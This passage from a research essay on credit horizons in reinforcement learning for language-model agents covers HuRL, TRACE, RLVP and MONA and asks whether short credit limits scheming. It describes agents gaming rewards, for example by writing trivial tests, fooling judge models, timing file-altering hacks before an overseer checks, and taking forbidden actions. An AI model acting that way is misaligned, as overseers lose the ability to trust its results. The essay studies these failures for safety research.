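Here s′ is the next state, and E averages over the states that could come next. With λ = 1, the heuristic drops out and the agent solves the original problem. With λ = 0, the agent optimizes each step on its own, and the heuristic replaces all later rewards. The λ = 0 case has the same form as MONA's objective, except that HuRL also allows forecasts based on an action's observed consequences. Farquhar and colleagues likewise describe adjusting how much of an agent's foresight comes from optimization and how much from approval.

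The table shows four settings for an original discount of 0.99. The horizon is 1/(1 − λγ), which is the sum of the weights on the current reward and all later ones. The last column gives the longest delay at which training still favours the trade of losing 0.2 now to gain 0.5 later, provided the heuristic doesn't predict the gain.

| Mixing value λ | New discount | Horizon in steps | Longest delay |
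|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 100 | 91 steps |
| 0.9 | 0.891 | about 9 | 7 steps |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | about 2 | 1 step |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | never favoured |

A good forecast can make a longer horizon safe. Take the tests-then-code task with γ = 1, and suppose a forecaster expects thorough tests to lead to code worth 0.9 and trivial tests to lead to code worth 0.3. The credit for writing the tests is then

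thorough: 0.8 + 0.9·(1 − λ) + 0.5·λ

trivial: 0.7 + 0.3·(1 − λ) + 1.0·λ

Thorough tests earn more as long as λ stays below about 0.64. Without the forecast, λ would have to stay below 0.2. If the forecaster predicted the pass rates themselves, 0.5 and 1.0, trivial tests would earn 0.4 more at every value of λ.

### Regret and bias

Cheng and colleagues prove that a policy's shortfall from the best possible return splits exactly into two parts:

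V* − V_π = regret + bias

Regret is what the agent loses by failing to find the best policy for the changed problem. Bias is what it loses because the changed problem differs from the original. Writing Ṽ for returns in the changed problem and a star for the best policy, they are

regret = λ·[ Ṽ* − Ṽ_π at the start ] + (1 − λ)/(1 − γ)·[ Ṽ* − Ṽ_π over the states that π visits ]

bias = [ V* − Ṽ* at the start ] + γ(1 − λ)/(1 − γ)·[ h − Ṽ* over the states that follow ]

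A shorter horizon makes regret easier to reduce, because the agent needs fewer attempts to learn a problem in which little depends on distant events. But it can introduce a large bias if the heuristic h is bad. The bias is zero when λ = 1, or at any λ if h equals V*. Adding the same number to h in every state changes neither the regret nor the bias, so h only needs to capture the differences between states accurately.

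A heuristic taken from a poor policy can still help an agent learn. In one small example, an agent stands in a row of ten cells with a small reward close by on its left, but the best policy goes right and accepts a loss on the way. At λ = 0.5 with no heuristic, the agent learns a short-sighted policy. Using that policy's value function as the heuristic doesn't help, but using the value function of an agent that moves at random does. Although random movement earns even less from the starting cell, its value function helps because its values follow the same trend across the row as those of the best policy.

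In this theorem, bias always counts as a loss, but it is a real loss only if the original reward measures what the developer wants. In the tests-then-code task, trivial tests earn the highest measured return, so a heuristic that steers the agent away from them creates bias by definition, even though that bias helps a developer who wants thorough tests.

Shortening the horizon can even speed up learning when it is combined with a heuristic. Cheng and colleagues found this on simulated robots, using heuristics fitted to recorded runs, whereas lowering the discount without a heuristic brought no further improvement. For a one-legged robot called Hopper, the best λ was close to 0.95, and performance fell when λ rose above 0.98.

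However, HuRL normally raises λ towards 1 during training. This makes sense if the heuristic is only meant to guide early learning, since the agent ends up optimizing the true long-run return, but it would undo a limit meant for safety. In the tests-then-code example, training would start to favour trivial tests once λ passed 0.64. A developer who wanted to keep the limit would have to hold λ fixed and accept the bias that remains. The best schedule for Hopper was nearly constant, so holding λ fixed need not always reduce performance much.

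### Discounts in language-model training

According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), developers of language models have rarely explored discount factors other than the usual 1. Ma and colleagues are among the few who compared two values, applying factors of 0.95 per turn and 1 (no discount) to ProCredit's turn-level returns. The table shows the percentage of tasks their agents completed with each.

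| Model size | GRPO | ProCredit, discount 0.95 | ProCredit, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 66.3 | 68.5 | 71.5 |
| 9B | 72.8 | 68.2 | 78.2 |
| 35B | 75.0 | 65.1 | 78.7 |

At the two larger sizes, the method beat GRPO without the discount but did worse than GRPO with it. Ma and colleagues attribute this to what they call a length tax. If an attempt succeeds after 10 turns, its first turn gets 0.95⁹, or 63%, of the final reward. If it succeeds after 30 turns, the first turn gets only 23%, even if the task needed all 30. The agents learned to use fewer turns, with runs 9% shorter than GRPO's at 4B and 20% shorter at 9B. Their failures were concentrated among the medium and hard tasks.

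This length penalty comes from discounting the final reward, which is not quite the same as using a short credit horizon. Step-only credit has no length penalty, because it gives an early step no share of the final reward. The discount also did not shorten the credit horizon of the whole update, since ProCredit includes an undiscounted advantage for the entire trajectory.

*GraphHCA* (2026) describes the same preference for short routes and another problem, which comes from the minimum value its method sets for any state. With a discount of 0.75, all states 17 or more steps from success fall to that minimum, so a promising state that far away gets the same value as a hopeless one. With a discount of 0.55, this happens at 8 steps. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a search agent also performed worse when the factor that carries credit between turns was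 lowered to 0.60, though the paper reports only one run for each setting.

*Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL* (2026) compares training a sales agent on full conversations with training it on single turns, where the reward combined a score for following the rules with a score for moving the customer towards a purchase. Single-turn training lowered the conversion rate from 24.4% to 21.6% and the compliance score from 66.7 to 60.1, and conversations grew from 9.9 to 12.0 turns. Shortening the credit horizon alone should hardly have affected compliance, because a turn either follows the rules or doesn't. But the agent also lost practice in conducting whole conversations, which may explain much of the damage. Training on full runs while crediting each step only for its own result would preserve that practice.

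*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares "step-level" credit with credit for the whole episode, using an agent in simulated households. The step-level credit is finer but still has a long horizon, because it compares the discounted returns that follow each step, and those include later rewards. The agent solved 84.6% of tasks with step-level credit alone, 85.9% with whole-episode credit, and 93.1% with an equal mixture. The small gap between the first two figures therefore doesn't show that shortening the credit horizon does little harm.

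### Looking a few turns ahead

The value of many useful actions becomes clear only a turn or two later. For example, a search returns a list of links, and the evidence appears when the agent opens one. In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how far ahead a local score should extend.

They trained search agents on questions whose answers require several documents. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model reads the transcript so far, and the algorithm computes how probable the correct answer would be as its next output. If ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the remaining gap is d = 0.1 − ℓ, and a tool call earns

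δ(k) = log( d(k) / d(k+1) )

Because of the logarithm, the reward for a call depends on the share of the gap it closes. Moving ℓ from −0.2 to −0.1 earns 0.41, while moving it from −5.1 to −5.0 earns only 0.02. As in potential-based shaping, the intermediate terms cancel, so an agent can't increase its total reward by repeating searches.

TRACE then averages each score with those of the next few calls. With a window of three calls and a discount of 0.8, the credit is

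c(k) = ( δ(k) + 0.8·δ(k+1) + 0.64·δ(k+2) ) / 2.44

In one run, the agent had to find the earlier name of the company behind a database. Its fourth, fifth and sixth calls scored −0.14, 0.43 and 5.44. The sixth scored highest because it revealed that a company named Errplane had become InfluxData. Under this formula, the fourth call earns 1.51, even though Tao and colleagues count it among the stalled attempts before the decisive search. A window credits useful preparation, but it also credits anything else the agent did shortly beforehand.

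This may be why an intermediate window worked best. A 4-billion-parameter agent answered 30.0% of questions on the benchmark BrowseComp-Plus without the local scores. It answered 34.7% and 35.6% with two moderate windows, and 28.9% with the longest. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference between the moderate windows means little, but the drop of more than six points from the best window to the longest is less likely to be noise. Accuracy also peaked at an intermediate weight on the local scores, rising from 33.6% to 35.6% as the weight increased and then falling to 31.1%.

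The full method did better than outcome-only GRPO on every benchmark, as the table of accuracies in percent shows.

| Benchmark | 4B, outcome only | 4B, TRACE | 30B, outcome only | 30B, TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (fixed collection of documents) | 30.0 | 35.6 | 36.4 | 42.6 |
| BrowseComp (open web) | 5.1 | 6.7 | 10.8 | 12.9 |
| GAIA (open web) | 38.8 | 44.6 | 45.6 | 52.0 |
| xbench-DeepSearch (open web, in Chinese) | 44.0 | 49.0 | 37.0 | 45.0 |
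| Average | 29.5 | 34.0 | 32.5 | 38.1 |

The agents had trained only on a fixed collection of documents, so their gains on the open web and in another language are evidence of transfer. But in the TravelPlanner study, the most detailed reward did not transfer best.

None of this shows that three turns of credit are enough. The advantage that trains the tool calls is

A(k) = A_outcome + 0.2·(turn credit)

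and the outcome advantage reaches every turn of the run. Turns near the end receive an additional share of it through their turn credit. Tao and colleagues varied the reach of an added local signal while the credit horizon remained the whole run.

Their score might still be a good basis for crediting shorter segments. It depends on the correct answer, not on the reward the agent eventually earns, so a trick that fools the final check would not by itself raise the scores of earlier turns. But it needs a short answer that the developer already knows. Tao and colleagues doubt that it would carry over directly to a coding agent that changes several files, or to an assistant whose users make requests with no single correct answer.

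### Penalizing forbidden actions on the spot

A local score can also cover only what an agent must not do. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, argue that software detects bad moves far more reliably than it detects progress. A program can check whether an agent phoned a customer outside business hours, but not whether the call brought a billing dispute closer to settlement.

In this method, fixed rules check every action against the situation in which the agent took it. A violation lowers the advantage of only that action's tokens, while meeting a requirement, such as authenticating before a call, raises it. The outcome reward still applies to the whole run. The algorithm normalizes the two signals separately before adding them, so that neither dominates.

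Li and Shi tested this on TerminalBench, where an agent types real commands into a computer and can do real damage, such as deleting a database. Over five runs, a 4-billion-parameter agent committed 0.66 violations per episode with the penalties and 3.71 without them. With the penalties, it also issued about 13 productive commands per episode instead of about 4, so it had not become passive. Both agents rarely completed a task, with success rates of 9.7% and 12.2%, a difference within the variation between runs. These results are therefore weak evidence of how much the penalties would lower the success rate of an agent that usually succeeds. On simpler simulated tasks in system administration and customer service, success stayed high while violations fell almost to zero.

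Two of their negative results matter for any form of local credit. When they trained a theorem prover on penalties for errors alone, it collapsed in all three runs, because an agent can avoid errors by attempting nothing. Step-only credit would lead to the same inaction if its overseer penalized faults but never rewarded useful work. They also replaced the rules with a judge, a copy of the agent's own model. It caught every violation, and 94% of the violations it reported were real. Even so, agents trained on its verdicts committed about 0.94 violations per episode, compared with 0.38 under the rules, and never completed the task.

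RLVP does not shorten the incentives for behaviour its rules permit. An early action that raises the final reward without breaking a rule still gets credit. A rule can forbid an agent to delete tests, but the agent can write trivial tests, or hint at an applicant's nationality through the tone of a summary, without breaking such a rule. The outcome reward also favours any undetected route to a forbidden result. Li and Shi fade out the penalties once violations become rare. They note that breaking rules often makes success more likely, so the outcome reward could bring the violations back. A developer who relied on the penalties for safety would do better to keep them, much as a safety limit would require a fixed λ in HuRL.

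### Where to cut

A segment with a hard boundary works differently from a discount. Rewards inside it count in full, later rewards do not count at all, and a forecast at the boundary replaces them:

A(t) = r(t) + … + r(end of segment) + h(state at the boundary) − b(t)

The revenue task could have three segments: turns 1 to 5 for gathering information, 6 and 7 for finding the fault, and 8 to 10 for repairing it. Under step-only credit, an overseer has to recognize that printing the column names is better than guessing again. With segments, the overseer only has to check after turn 5 whether the agent has found the script, the table and the names. The overseer makes three judgements instead of ten, and each is about something easier to inspect. But the agent could then carry out a hack that takes up to five turns, such as altering a file early in a segment, knowing that the overseer will read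 it at the end.

Where a segment ends can matter more than how long it is. In the tests-then-code task, a two-step segment is enough to reward writing trivial tests, whereas a segment of five turns spent reading files carries much less risk. It therefore makes sense to end a segment wherever the agent produces something that a later check depends on, and to use longer segments elsewhere.

Existing methods with "segment" in their names use segments to estimate credit over long horizons more accurately, rather than to cut it off. *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) reduces credit only at segment boundaries, so later rewards still reach earlier segments. *Segment Policy Optimization* (2025) has the model finish its answer several times from each boundary, and computes a segment's advantage as the change in average final reward between its start and its end.

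Shorter horizons can also improve performance, as *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) shows for agents that learn from recorded data. Computing value estimates over several steps at once, so that fewer estimates build on one another, improved results on many tasks, including final performance. Splitting the policy into a planner and an executor helped on other tasks, some of which were hard to solve even once without the split. Distant rewards still counted, so these agents had no safety limit.

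The main options compare as follows.

| Form of credit | Performance | Demands on the grader | Limit on goal scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectory | Strong where attempts sometimes succeed, with no signal when all of them fail | Must judge the final result correctly | None within the run |
| Local penalties plus outcome | Similar to outcome-only training in RLVP, at low success | Must recognize forbidden actions, which fixed rules do best | None, apart from plans that need a forbidden action |
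| Segments of several turns | Untested with hard boundaries on language-model agents | Must judge the state at each boundary without using the eventual outcome | Penalizes sacrifices across a boundary, but habits from inside a segment can carry over |
| Step only, with approval | Good in MONA's two-step tasks, unknown for long runs | Must recognize every useful preparation in advance | Penalizes any sacrifice of the current score, but not long-range plans that cost nothing now |

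Crediting segments looks like the most promising compromise for long agent runs, because it lets developers focus their limited judgement on the points where an agent could corrupt its own evaluation. In the MONA gridworld, a range of intermediate horizons was both safe and effective. It is not yet known whether a comparable range exists for language-model agents, and the answer would probably differ by task.

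### Useful work from short-term goals

If short credit did produce models that care only about the near future, they would be of little use unless people could use them for long projects. Carlsmith argues that they could do much of the work that matters most to him, research on making AI safe. Models can write papers under fairly quick supervision, run short experiments, look for bugs in a codebase, and attack a system to test its defences. None of these tasks seems to him to require a long-term goal, though each needs someone who can judge the results.

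He extends the argument to projects that people could not plan themselves. In his example, someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. An AI proposes a plan, then suggests each next step as events unfold. It cares only about the reward for its current proposal and is too weak to seize control of that reward. If the person can recognize good steps without being able to invent them, the AI's best strategy is to propose steps that actually lead to the money. The AI can therefore guide a project lasting more than a year without having any goal that extends beyond the next reward.

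A failure of judgement would also be milder than many people fear. If the AI can persuade the person to reward plans that don't work, it will produce attractive but ineffective plans, but its goal gives it no reason to prefer plans for taking power.

This argument depends on the same overseer as MONA does, and Carlsmith lists several reasons for pessimism. Some essential tasks may be so difficult that people can't check the work. Developers may not have enough control over a model's goals to keep them short-term. Someone could easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one. And even if the approach works, it may not be competitive with training a model directly on the long-term goal.

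Carlsmith also observes that people don't want purely short-term behaviour from their models. A company that trains a model to be harmless wants it to refuse help with a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. Nobody would accept an agent that finished its task by poisoning the next century's drinking water. A model that cared only about its current turn would not care about such distant consequences, so its overseers would have to consider them instead. Carlsmith considers this possible, but thinks people may well train models with long-term goals anyway.

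### Who would bear the cost

AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* distinguishes three ways a system can fall behind its rivals. It can perform worse, cost more to build and run, or become available later. Short credit could cause all three. Customers would get a less capable agent. The extra cost would fall on the developer first, and it grows quickly. If an agent attempts the revenue task eight times, outcome-only training needs eight checks that a program can run. Step-only credit needs 80 judgements, and the version with three segments needs 24. Collecting these judgements, and replacing judges that the agent has learned to fool, would also delay the release.

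Short credit would mostly benefit people other than the developer and its customers, because they would be most of the victims if a scheming model did serious harm. A company therefore has less reason to use short credit than society has to want it, and a company that uses it alone may lose business to competitors. Requiring it of every developer would remove most of that disadvantage, although customers would still get weaker agents for a while.

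The essay *against ubiquitous alignment taxes* is more optimistic. An alignment tax is what a developer gives up to make a system safer, and the essay argues that limiting the planning horizon would impose almost none. Planning billions of years ahead, as the AI does in classic stories about filling the universe with paperclips, has no value to anyone today. The essay also expects a few fairly conservative technology giants to dominate the market, and such companies could tolerate a small tax.

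That argument is convincing for a limit of billions of years, but customers do pay for work that takes hours or weeks, and a credit horizon of one turn affects that work. Training already keeps credit within the longer limit, because no training run lasts long enough for a reward from the distant future to reach an update. Goals of that scope could arise only through generalization from shorter tasks, or from what the model learned before reinforcement learning. Cutting credit from a whole run to a few turns might make such goals less likely, but it would make the model less useful to customers for a reduction in risk that is uncertain.
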